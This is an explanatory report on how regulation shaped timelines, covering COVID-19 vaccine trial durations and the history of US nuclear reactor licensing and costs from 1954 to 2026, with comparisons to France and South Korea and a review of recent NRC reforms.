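$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{15000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 5\%$$

A trial of that size can easily miss much rarer harms, however long it lasts. Severe allergic reactions, for example, occurred at a rate of 2.5 per million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 11.1 per million doses of Pfizer's. Health officials measured those rates only after the public had received millions of doses. The two-month rule was a sensible protection against harms that appear late, but the FDA had to rely on monitoring after authorisation to detect very rare ones.

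### How much faster could it go?

Money and priority can shorten the gaps between trials, add sites and volunteers, and reduce the wait for factories, but they can do much less to shorten the time needed to dose people and observe how their bodies respond. Moderna's second dose came 28 days after the first, with two months of follow-up after that. Even if all 30,000 people had received their first dose on the same day, Phase 3 would have taken about 89 days. It took 126 days to reach an application, so faster enrolment and analysis could have saved about five weeks at most.

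More time could probably have been saved in the spring. Phases 1 and 2 took 133 days before Phase 3 began, although a volunteer's response to two doses can be measured in about six weeks. Some of the extra time was spent testing several doses and preparing a very large trial. CEPI estimates that a developer using the best practices of 2020 throughout, and still completing Phase 3, could win authorisation in 250 to 300 days, compared with 326 for the first COVID-19 vaccine.

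CEPI aims to have a vaccine developed and approved within 100 days in the next pandemic. COVID-19 had killed about 200,000 people by day 100 and 1.6 million by day 326 (Healio's *CEPI's moon shot developing pandemic vaccines in 100 days* (2022)). CEPI's plan allows five weeks to adapt an existing prototype, eight weeks for trials and one week for approval. That leaves no time to wait for infections among trial participants, so regulators would authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk based on immune responses. Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, propose that developers take whole libraries of vaccines through Phase 1 or 2 before any outbreak, so that some of the evidence is gathered before the 100 days begin.

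An immune response is a surrogate endpoint, and it could mislead, as PSA can in prostate cancer. But in a pandemic, researchers would discover the mistake within months rather than after 18 years, as long as they could still compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. Authorisation makes that comparison harder to maintain. Moderna had expected people to stay in its trial for about 25 months, and the FDA did not consider an emergency authorisation in itself a reason to vaccinate everyone in the placebo group. Moderna offered them the vaccine anyway, and its report on the placebo-controlled part of the trial ends at 26 March 2021, eight months after the first injection.

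## US power reactors from 1954 to 1996, compared with France and South Korea

Vaccine makers could mass-produce doses before approval because the government had agreed to share the loss if a trial failed. American electricity companies took a similar risk with every reactor, usually without that protection, because they had to build it before they could get a licence to run it. They ordered more than 200 reactors between 1965 and 1976, but none after 1978. Changing safety rules made many of those plants slower and far more expensive to build. The rules explain the end of the orders less well, because most of the drop in orders came several years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

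### Permission to build an unfinished design

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and set out a two-step procedure for licensing private reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, by the NRC historians Walker and Wellock (2010), explains that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) granted a construction permit, the first step, without requiring a finished design. It needed only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. The company completed the design during construction, while AEC staff studied open safety questions and ordered changes. Officials knew this approach was debatable, but every reactor was still partly an experiment, and waiting for complete answers would have delayed a technology that Congress wanted quickly.

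The construction permit therefore settled little. If the regulator adopted a stricter rule for pipes in the fifth year of construction, the company had to meet it to get an operating licence, even if that meant tearing out pipes that had complied when workers installed them. In the industry, a "backfit" is a safety change that a regulator orders on a plant already licensed or under construction. A second hearing also gave opponents another chance to object, and by then the company had spent most of its money and could hardly abandon the project.

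Companies added to the problem by starting before their designs were complete. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, notes that critics have widely blamed incomplete designs for mishaps, delays and cost overruns. During the review for an operating licence, a company had to amend its safety analysis whenever the design changed or the regulator's staff found the analysis inadequate. Benson found that a plant with one standard deviation more amendments than average waited about 29 per cent longer for its licence, although a long review also leaves more time for amendments. A few plants that shared a standard design, such as Callaway and Wolf Creek, needed fewer amendments than others of their time.

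### The AEC as promoter and regulator

Congress told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress of plans to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners granted the permit by three to one. One of the majority explained that waiting for better assurance "might delay a very important program".

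Congress responded in 1957 by requiring a public hearing on every reactor application and making the advisers' reports public. The AEC's haste and secrecy thus helped cause the hearings that the industry later complained about.

The AEC also influenced which type of reactor came first, mainly by subsidising small trial plants. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports that the light-water reactor had emerged as the most promising type by 1962, while gas-cooled and breeder reactors were still in development. Licensing had caused little delay by then, so it cannot explain why light-water reactors reached the market first.

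Reactor sales rose rapidly after General Electric agreed in 1963 to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts, but persuaded electricity companies that nuclear power could compete with coal. Before Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, most of them about twice its size, although nobody had yet run a reactor that big.

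Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent, so the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increases of those years to bottlenecks at the AEC, construction firms and equipment suppliers. They think interveners, the people and groups who formally opposed a plant at its hearings, played only a minor role before 1970.

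The larger reactors also raised a new danger. If one lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling failed, the molten fuel might break through the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break that had drained the original coolant, without reaching the core. The model was very different from a real reactor, but the result cast doubt on the AEC's methods of prediction.

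The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It had also been moving money from light-water safety research to breeder reactors, the reverse of differential technological development. In June 1971 it published interim rules on emergency cooling. The hearings on them took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The AEC then applied the final rules to reactors it had already licensed, which Benson describes as a rare step for a major new requirement. In 1974 Congress voted to split the agency and give its regulatory work to the NRC.

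### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

A law that took effect in January 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC interpreted it narrowly, planning to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss the environment at a hearing only if someone there raised the subject. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and on 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to make its own assessment of every plant, including effects unrelated to radiation. It chose not to appeal, and reactor licensing stopped for 18 months while it rewrote its procedures.

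Benson calculated how long successful applications took before and after the ruling.

| Timing of the application | Average months for a construction permit | Average months for an operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before the ruling | 14 | 21 |
| Under review at the time | 40 | 46 |
| Filed after the ruling | 33 | 82 |

The ruling cannot explain all of this, since reviews of construction permits were already getting longer in the late 1960s. The 82-month figure also overstates the wait for a decision. Companies applied for the operating licence while they were still building, so the review took longer if a company slowed construction to save money.

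Interveners rarely won their arguments. In a 1979 study of construction permit hearings, which Benson summarises, Cohen found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet hearings with objections about accidents took 11 months longer than others from the same year, and those with objections about the environmental assessment took six months longer. Cohen concluded that the delays came mostly from the regulators' own doubts about safety, and that legal manoeuvres seldom worked. Plants with real safety problems presumably attracted more objections.

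Montgomery and Quirk blame most of the cost growth after 1970 on changes that interveners brought about for the whole industry, such as environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. This need not contradict Cohen, because opponents could lose nearly every hearing and still make all reactors more expensive. Companies also had to keep up with a growing volume of official advice on how to comply. In 1973 the AEC issued 36 new guides on the design and construction of nuclear plants, and in 1978 the NRC revised 30.

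### Three Mile Island and the unfinished plants

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel did not make the leak clear, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which had started as designed. About half the core melted. Regulators had expected a serious accident to begin with a large broken pipe and paid much less attention to small faults and human error.

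The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It wrote new requirements for control rooms, operator training and emergency planning, and began stationing at least two inspectors at every site. Over the next decade it granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received their construction permits in the mid-1970s. Their owners had to meet the new requirements in plants that were already partly built.

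The best-known estimate of the cost comes from a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It uses overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. Among US reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and later finished, the median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, as Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Construction times also rose sharply, though St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

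Pielke considers new requirements for half-built plants the best-documented cause of rising US costs. That may well be right, but the accident did not cause all of the 2.8-fold difference. The average cost of new reactors had already risen from $217 per kilowatt in 1972 to $560 in 1976, according to figures that Montgomery and Quirk took from government reports. General prices rose by only 67 per cent over the longer period from 1968 to 1976. The fixed-price contracts also make some earlier plants look cheaper than they were, because the manufacturers absorbed the losses.

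Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, agree that the accident raised costs but argue that overnight cost hides much of the damage. If a company spends an overnight cost $C$ evenly over $T$ years and pays interest at a rate $r$, the finished plant costs

$$C \times \frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

At 10 per cent interest, a plant that takes 6 years to build costs 1.37 times its overnight cost, and one that takes 12 years costs 1.93 times. Doubling the construction time therefore adds about 41 per cent to the total, even if the overnight cost stays the same. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for those begun in the mid-1970s. For plants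 with the same overnight cost, that change would nearly double the total. Overnight cost is still useful for studying safety rules, because it separates the extra work from the effect of interest rates.

### Shoreham and Seabrook

The Long Island Lighting Company got permission to build its Shoreham reactor in 1973. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring every plant to have an evacuation plan for the surrounding ten miles, drawn up with state and local officials. The NRC had no power to make those officials take part, so a state could try to block a finished reactor by refusing. New York refused, arguing that Long Island could not be evacuated in an accident. The company completed the plant, and the NRC allowed the reactor to run at low power. But Shoreham never operated commercially, because the company agreed not to run it in return for concessions from the state.

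Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC changed its rule so that it could judge a plan written by the company alone, on the assumption that officials would help in a real emergency. Seabrook got its operating licence in 1990, 17 years after its owners applied to build it. Yankee Rowe, a much smaller reactor in Massachusetts, had gone from application to operating licence in four years, from 1956 to 1960, without any protest.

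Shoreham shows how much a company could lose under the two-step system, since the rule that doomed the plant did not exist when construction began. But it is an extreme case, and long delays also had other causes. Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee did not start up until 1996. Benson found few signs of state opposition there and attributes the delay to a suspension of construction.

### Where the extra money went

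Eash-Gates and colleagues used 61 categories of cost for a standard Westinghouse plant to examine what drove the increase. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the growth in overnight cost came from indirect expenses, such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings. The other 28 per cent came from the materials, labour and equipment that went into the plant itself.

Regulation explains only part of the 72 per cent. A government database from 1988 lists several causes: new rules, companies' reactions to them, designs that changed during building, too little time for engineers to work ahead of construction crews, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Many of these made the others worse. When a rule changed, engineers had to redraw plans while crews waited, and a company that had started with an incomplete design had more to redraw.

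To separate the causes, the researchers modelled one part of the plant, the containment building, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase in its direct cost to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, roughly 40 per cent to workers' performance declining for reasons other than compliance with rules, and the remaining 30 per cent to research and redesign.

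The 30 per cent figure is the closest there is to a measurement of safety rules' share of the cost increase, but it covers only the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost. Of the increase in the building's cost, 80 per cent came after 1987, when Westinghouse switched to a design with a much thicker steel shell. The figure also leaves out indirect effects of regulation. For example, the researchers counted companies' new quality-assurance programmes partly as research, although NRC requirements had prompted them. For the containment building, 30 per cent is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

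Work at US reactor sites became much slower. In 1987, crews installed 40 per cent less steel and 50 per cent less concrete per hour of labour than in 1976. Productivity fell throughout American construction, but five to six times as fast at nuclear sites. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, which suggests that the NRC's response was an important cause.

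Poor management was another cause. A survey at six plants found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. Missing materials and tools accounted for 27 per cent of that lost time, or about a fifth of all scheduled hours. Better planning could have avoided much of this under any set of safety rules.

### Did licensing stop the orders?

Benson found no case in which the regulator formally refused a licence. Companies withdrew every application that failed. The regulator could still discourage a project without formally refusing it, and companies abandoned planned reactors in New York City and near California's San Andreas fault after AEC staff indicated that approval was unlikely. A company might also withdraw because it expected years of delay. But the dates on which companies placed and cancelled orders, which Montgomery and Quirk collected, suggest that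 licensing alone did not cause the industry's collapse.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 1 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

Orders peaked just after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, while the AEC was holding hearings on emergency cooling. They collapsed in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, and Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 per cent of all US cancellations came before the accident. The sudden fall from 33 orders to 4 looks more like a response to the economic shock that followed the 1973 oil embargo than a delayed reaction to the new rules, though companies may have taken a few years to realise how much those rules would cost them.

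Electricity use grew by 7 per cent a year in the 1960s, according to What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power*, and growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. A company that expected 7 per cent growth would plan to nearly double its supply in ten years. If growth turned out to be a hypothetical 3 per cent, it would need only 34 per cent more, and would have good reason to cancel or postpone reactors even if licences were easy to get. Montgomery and Quirk report that companies did postpone construction because of weak demand or trouble raising money, so some of the longer building times were the companies' own choice.

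High interest rates raised the cost of reactors especially sharply because companies had to spend so much before selling any electricity. Licensing delays then made the interest bill larger, and the higher the rate, the more each month of delay added. The effects of patents and long cancer trials multiply in a similar way.

Most likely, weak demand and expensive borrowing ended the boom, and changing rules made the remaining plants so expensive that companies had little interest in ordering more. Even the industry's World Nuclear Association, in *Nuclear Power in the USA*, attributes the long gap in construction largely to cheaper gas-fired power, along with the frequent delays of the 1970s and 1980s.

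Delays to reactors also helped their main competitor, coal. In the late 1960s critics wanted the AEC to limit the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers. The AEC objected that coal plants also discharged hot water but would not face the same limits. Congress later passed a law that covered most coal plants, but they faced no equivalent of the rules about meltdowns. Slower reactor licensing probably led Americans to burn more coal, though this was not reordering in the strict sense because both technologies were already in use.

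### France and South Korea

In France a single national company, EdF, bought the reactors and built them in series of similar designs. South Korea centralised the work further, and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power designs, builds, owns and runs every reactor in the country. The South Korean programme began with large imported reactors, so it skipped the experimental stage. Opponents in both countries had fewer opportunities to intervene than in the United States, where they could use two sets of hearings, the federal courts and state governments.

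In a 2016 paper, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs rose much more slowly in most other countries than in the United States, and fell steadily in South Korea. Nordhaus argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that the evidence for dramatic escalation comes entirely from the United States. The institute campaigns for cheaper nuclear power, but its critics Koomey, Hultman and Grubler also have a stake in the argument, because they wrote the earlier studies of US and French costs that the 2016 paper set out to correct.

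Koomey and colleagues objected that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era. The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Koomey and colleagues also complained that they could not check the data because it had not been released. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but that does not make the Korean figures more reliable.

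The French dispute is about a 2012 report by the Cour des Comptes, the national audit office, which put construction costs at €73 billion. Koomey and colleagues say that it left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and that EdF reported another €23 billion in interest:

$$73 + 10 + 23 = €106 \text{ billion}$$

By their account, the 2016 paper therefore understates the total by 31 per cent. Most of the gap is interest, which overnight costs exclude by definition. The missing €10 billion is a more serious error, but it affects the trend only if the omitted costs fell more heavily on later reactors than earlier ones. The audit office also combined the costs of reactors in pairs, which hides differences between them. French costs rose, and the dispute is over how much. Neither side has shown that they rose as much as American costs.

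Repeating a design seems to have helped in France, where a study cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found lower costs when the same firm built several reactors of one model. In the United States, however, they found that costs rose for all four of the most common standard designs, and that the first plant was the cheapest in three of them. Across the whole US industry, cost per kilowatt increased 2.15-fold with each doubling of total capacity. American builders had less chance to learn from repetition because plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways and the rules kept changing.

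*Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) reports that construction times have generally risen in Western countries but stayed fairly short in East Asia, and suggests that the power of local governments is part of the reason. Shoreham fits that explanation. France fits it less well, because its costs rose even though the country is centralised. South Korea also had one experienced builder and a steady series of projects, unlike the United States. The comparison is good evidence that reactors need not become as expensive as American ones did, but it cannot show how much of the difference licensing caused.

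### What closer scrutiny bought

Some of the stricter rules followed accidents. In March 1975, a technician checking for air leaks with a lighted candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. At Three Mile Island four years later, the containment building held even though half the core had melted. Fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor, and studies over two decades found no increase in cancer nearby that they could attribute to the accident. Walker and Wellock credit the regulators' insistence on several layers of protection, although it sometimes led to expensive equipment that added little safety.

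Benson tested whether plants that faced closer scrutiny were safer afterwards. The study covered 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020 and counted the reports that owners had to send the NRC about events such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. Benson compared reactors at the same point in time, and adjusted for their age, size and builders' experience. A 1 per cent longer review for the operating licence went with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. The average review grew from 21 months to 82 after Calvert Cliffs, which corresponds to

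$$\left(\frac{82}{21}\right)^{-0.4} \approx 0.58$$

or 42 per cent fewer reported events.

Benson does not claim to have shown that the reviews caused the improvement. A company that took longer to get its licence may have spent the time testing equipment for its own reasons. Longer reviews for construction permits made no apparent difference, nor did more state objections or amendments. The reports mostly cover minor events. Fewer minor events might mean a lower risk of a meltdown, but meltdowns are too rare for anyone to check.

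Safety improved much more after the plants were running. By 2020 a typical reactor filed about 97 per cent fewer reports than it had in 1984, and Benson found no sign that newer reactors were safer than older ones. A 2001 change in the reporting rules may explain part of the fall, but most of it came earlier. As far as these reports can measure safety, better operation and continued oversight probably improved it more than the extra years of licensing did.

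## Reform of US reactor licensing, 1989 to 2026

The NRC has loosened reactor licensing twice. In 1989 it began offering a single licence to build and run a plant. It eventually licensed 14 reactors this way, and companies have finished two of them. Since 2024 Congress and President Trump have pushed the agency to decide faster, and in 2026 it reviewed construction permits in roughly half the time it took in the 1970s. After both reforms, construction costs seem to have held back more projects than the wait for permission.

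### One licence in place of two

The 1989 rules, known as Part 52 after their place in the federal code, let a company settle most safety questions before it starts building. A manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design. Before choosing a reactor, an electricity company can get an early site permit, which settles whether a location is suitable. It can then apply for a combined licence that relies on the permit and a certified design, although eCFR's *Subpart C—Combined Licenses* doesn't require it to use either.

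Opponents can get a second hearing only by showing that the finished plant has probably failed one of the inspections or tests in its licence. A state would therefore find it much harder to keep a finished plant from operating, as New York did at Shoreham.

In return, the company needs a nearly complete design before it can start building. The early steps can also be slow. According to the NRC's *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*, the early site permit took six years for a site in New Jersey, from 2010 to 2016, and three years and seven months for the Clinch River site in Tennessee.

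For 18 years no company applied for a combined licence. The first application came in July 2007, for a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs, two years after Congress had offered tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delay. A better licence had not been enough to attract applications without subsidies and an expectation of growing demand. The NRC was then still revising the procedure. It had proposed changes to Part 52 in 2003 and a complete rewrite in 2006, and it published the final version in August 2007 (Federal Register, 2007).

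### Fourteen licences and two reactors

The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists every combined licence the agency has issued. The table adds the year each company applied.

| Plant | Reactors | Applied | Licensed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia | 2 | 2008 | February 2012 | Running |
| Summer, South Carolina | 2 | 2008 | March 2012 | Abandoned during construction, licences ended 2019 |
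| Fermi, Michigan | 1 | 2008 | May 2015 | Not built, licence still held |
| South Texas Project | 2 | 2007 | February 2016 | Not built, licences ended 2018 |
| Levy, Florida | 2 | 2008 | October 2016 | Not built, licences ended 2018 |
| William States Lee, South Carolina | 2 | 2007 | December 2016 | Not built, licences still held |
| North Anna, Virginia | 1 | 2007 | June 2017 | Not built, licence still held |
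| Turkey Point, Florida | 2 | 2009 | April 2018 | Not built, licences still held |

Other companies gave up before the NRC decided. An NRC list of withdrawn applications includes Calvert Cliffs, Callaway, Grand Gulf, Bellefonte and Victoria County.

Ten of the 14 licensed reactors never reached construction, which suggests that permission was not the main obstacle. By the time companies received most of the licences, gas had become cheap, demand for electricity had hardly grown since the 2008 recession, and the first two construction projects were going badly.

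Licensing may still partly explain why some licences went unused, for two reasons. First, the reviews took from about four years to more than nine, so a company that might have built in 2010 got its answer when gas was cheaper. Companies caused some of this delay themselves, because a company that has lost interest in a project does not hurry its application. Second, the cost of meeting safety rules may make a plant too expensive to build even after it is licensed, and a count of unused licences cannot show how often that happened.

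### Vogtle after the licence

Georgia Power and its partners received their licence for Vogtle 3 and 4 in February 2012. They expected to spend about $14 billion and to start the reactors in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, and the total cost was about $35 billion, including financing.

The NRC's review had taken just under four years, and each reactor was about seven years late, so an instant licence would have saved less time than the construction overrun added. The extra interest from the delay explains less than half of the cost increase. By the formula used earlier for interest during construction, stretching a project from 5 years to 12 at 5 per cent interest adds about 21 per cent to the total cost, whereas Vogtle's cost rose by 150 per cent.

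Most of the problems arose during construction. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed engineering of its AP1000 reactor when work began. Factories delivered prefabricated sections late or with defects, and few American firms or workers had built a reactor before. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. The owners of the Summer plant, which used the same design, abandoned the project that July after spending about $9 billion.

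Licensing added to the problems of building the AP1000. The NRC had certified the design in 2006, but in 2009 it required new reactor designs to withstand the crash of a large airliner, and Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building. The combined licence also made small changes harder. In 2012 workers at Vogtle laid reinforcing steel that differed from the approved design, and the licence holder had to get an amendment before it could pour the foundation.

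The end of the project is better evidence that the NRC was not holding up the owners. In the summer of 2022 they reported that Vogtle 3 had met all of its roughly 400 inspection and test criteria, and within a week the NRC allowed them to load fuel. The reactor took almost another year to enter service. China's first AP1000, under a different regulator, also started more than four years late, which suggests that the delays came from the new design and its supply chain more than from anything specific to the NRC.

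Construction was therefore the binding constraint at Vogtle, the one whose removal would have brought electricity soonest. The 1989 reform worked as promised in one respect, since nobody blocked the finished plant, but it could not make an unfinished design easy to build.

### Rules written for water

Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 52* lists seven designs as certified, all of them light-water reactors. One reason is that the NRC's rules were developed around that type. They specify, for example, how well emergency water must cool the fuel after a pipe breaks. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs at close to atmospheric pressure and can have different accidents, such as sodium fires. Its developer has to show which rules do not apply, propose replacements and supply test data that the NRC may never have seen. The developer of a water-cooled reactor can reuse criteria and computer models that the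 agency has accepted for decades.

Even a water-cooled design could be hard to license if it was unusual. NuScale applied at the end of 2016 to certify a small reactor that would cool itself without pumps. The company says it spent more than $500 million on the design and application. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, and the agency took another 29 months to turn the certification into a rule.

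By then the certified design was out of date. NuScale had raised the output of each reactor from 50 megawatts to 77 and needed a further approval, which it got in 2025. Its first customers, a group of local electricity suppliers in and around Utah, had already cancelled in November 2023 after the expected price of power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

In March 2020 Oklo applied for a combined licence for a 1.5-megawatt reactor that would use liquid metal instead of water to carry heat. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, saying that Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which components safety depended on. The company was free to apply again.

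Kairos Power's experience suggests that Oklo's missing evidence mattered more to the refusal than any mismatch between the rules and its choice of coolant. Kairos got a permit under the same rules in December 2023 for a test reactor cooled by molten salt. It had spent years discussing its methods with NRC staff before applying. The comparison is imperfect because a test reactor has to meet a lower standard than a commercial one.

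Congress had tried to deal with the mismatch in 2019 by telling the NRC to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The resulting rules, Part 53, require a developer to identify what could go wrong, say what each safety feature must do in response, and show that the feature can do it, whereas the old rules often require the developer to install a particular safety system.

The NRC explains, however, that the evidence required under Part 53 closely matches the older requirement, and that developers must still rely on a combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience. Water-cooled reactors have thousands of reactor-years of operating experience, while most new designs have almost none. A neutral rule will therefore still favour water-cooled designs for some time, with some justification, because regulators know less about the alternatives.

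There is no clear case in which the licensing rules' bias toward water-cooled reactors let one overtake another type that was otherwise ready. Light-water reactors came first in the 1960s because of subsidies and early orders, before licensing caused much delay. The rules that followed probably helped them keep their lead, but other types had their own problems. The Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, broke down so often that its owner closed it in 1989 after about ten years. The bias did make other designs harder to license, and it may have discouraged some developers from applying.

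### A deadline of 18 months

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay the NRC and told the agency to license reactors efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

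The order sets a limit of 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year for an application to keep an old one running. The NRC may pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. To enforce the limits, the agency must cap the hourly fees it can recover, which, according to the order, reward slow reviews. It must also set strict conditions for demanding backfits, the design changes during construction that have long been a problem.

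The FDA received money for more reviewers along with its 1992 deadlines. The order that set the NRC's deadlines instead instructed the agency to cut staff, although the teams that license new reactors may grow. The order also required the NRC to propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within 18, by 23 November 2026. The agency missed that date. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters in September 2026 that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

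Much of the revision came out in 2026:

| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May | Separate licensing rules for microreactors, which are very small and factory-built | Proposed |
| July | A 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed |
| September | Changes to licensing and oversight, including earthquake standards, control-room staffing and backfits | Proposed |
| October | Use of evidence from reactors that the Energy or War Department has authorised | Final |
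| October | Faster hearings | Final |
| November | Fewer reviews by the independent safety committee | Final |

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) suggests that the July proposal may be the most consequential in a generation. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the September proposal would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. It would also remove the expiry date from standard design approvals, so a manufacturer with slow sales would not have to renew its approval.

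The hearing rule may save the most time. Judges used to wait for NRC staff to finish their technical review before hearing objections. They will now start hearing an objection as soon as practicable after admitting it, even if the review is unfinished. The NRC expects most cases to take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). COVID-19 vaccine makers similarly saved months by overlapping their trials. The drawback of the hearing rule is that opponents may have to argue about an unfinished staff analysis.

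### The Energy Department's reactors

The Department of Energy can authorise experimental reactors without an NRC licence, and another order of May 2025 required it to use that power quickly. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects and set a target of three working reactors by 4 July 2026.

Four reactors met the 4 July deadline. Reactors built by Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, in June, and Deployable Energy's followed on 1 July. Aalo Atomics' reactor in Idaho reached it 20 minutes into 4 July, less than eight months after the company broke ground (World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026)). Oklo announced in August that a small reactor for testing isotope production had also reached criticality, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones*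 (2026). This reactor is separate from the power reactor that the NRC had turned down.

Eight months is very quick, but these projects were much easier than a commercial power station. Aalo's test was what the Department of Energy (2026) called a "zero-power" demonstration, in which the reactor sustained a chain reaction but made almost no heat. Such a test checks the fuel, the controls and the physics of the core, but it gives little evidence of whether the cooling works at full power or how materials hold up over years of use. Aalo plans a 10-megawatt version for 2027, which would be a better test.

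The October rule lets a developer use evidence from these projects in a commercial application. The order had gone further and called for the NRC to look only at new risks, not ones the other department had already addressed. The final rule puts more of the burden on the developer. According to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026), the developer must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Evidence from a zero-power test would probably settle only a small part of such an application.

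If the rule works well, it will shorten the time companies spend gathering evidence, which deadlines for reviewers cannot do. It also gives the companies that the Energy Department chose in 2025 a head start over their rivals, because they can build a prototype without an NRC licence and then use the results to get one. The department's selection could therefore determine which new design reaches the market first.

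### The permits of 2026

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in the first eleven months of 2026. The third, for Dow's Long Mott plant in Texas, was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years (NRC 2026). The table shows the time from application to permit or licence, and includes three earlier reviews for comparison. The application dates for the two Kairos projects come from a 2024 edition of the NRC's *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*.

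| Project | Type of reactor | Permission | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Large, light-water | Combined licence, February 2012 | 47 |
| Kairos Hermes | Molten-salt-cooled, test | Construction permit, December 2023 | 26 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | Molten-salt-cooled, test | Construction permits, November 2024 | 16 |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | Sodium-cooled | Construction permit, March 2026 | 23 |
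| TVA, Clinch River | Small, light-water | Construction permit, September 2026 | 16 |
| Dow, Long Mott | Gas-cooled | Construction permit, November 2026 | 19 |

The agency's figures are slightly shorter because it counts from the date it accepts an application. By that measure, Clinch River took 14 months, four fewer than planned (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026)). Construction permits also took 14 months on average before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, and 33 months for applications filed after it.

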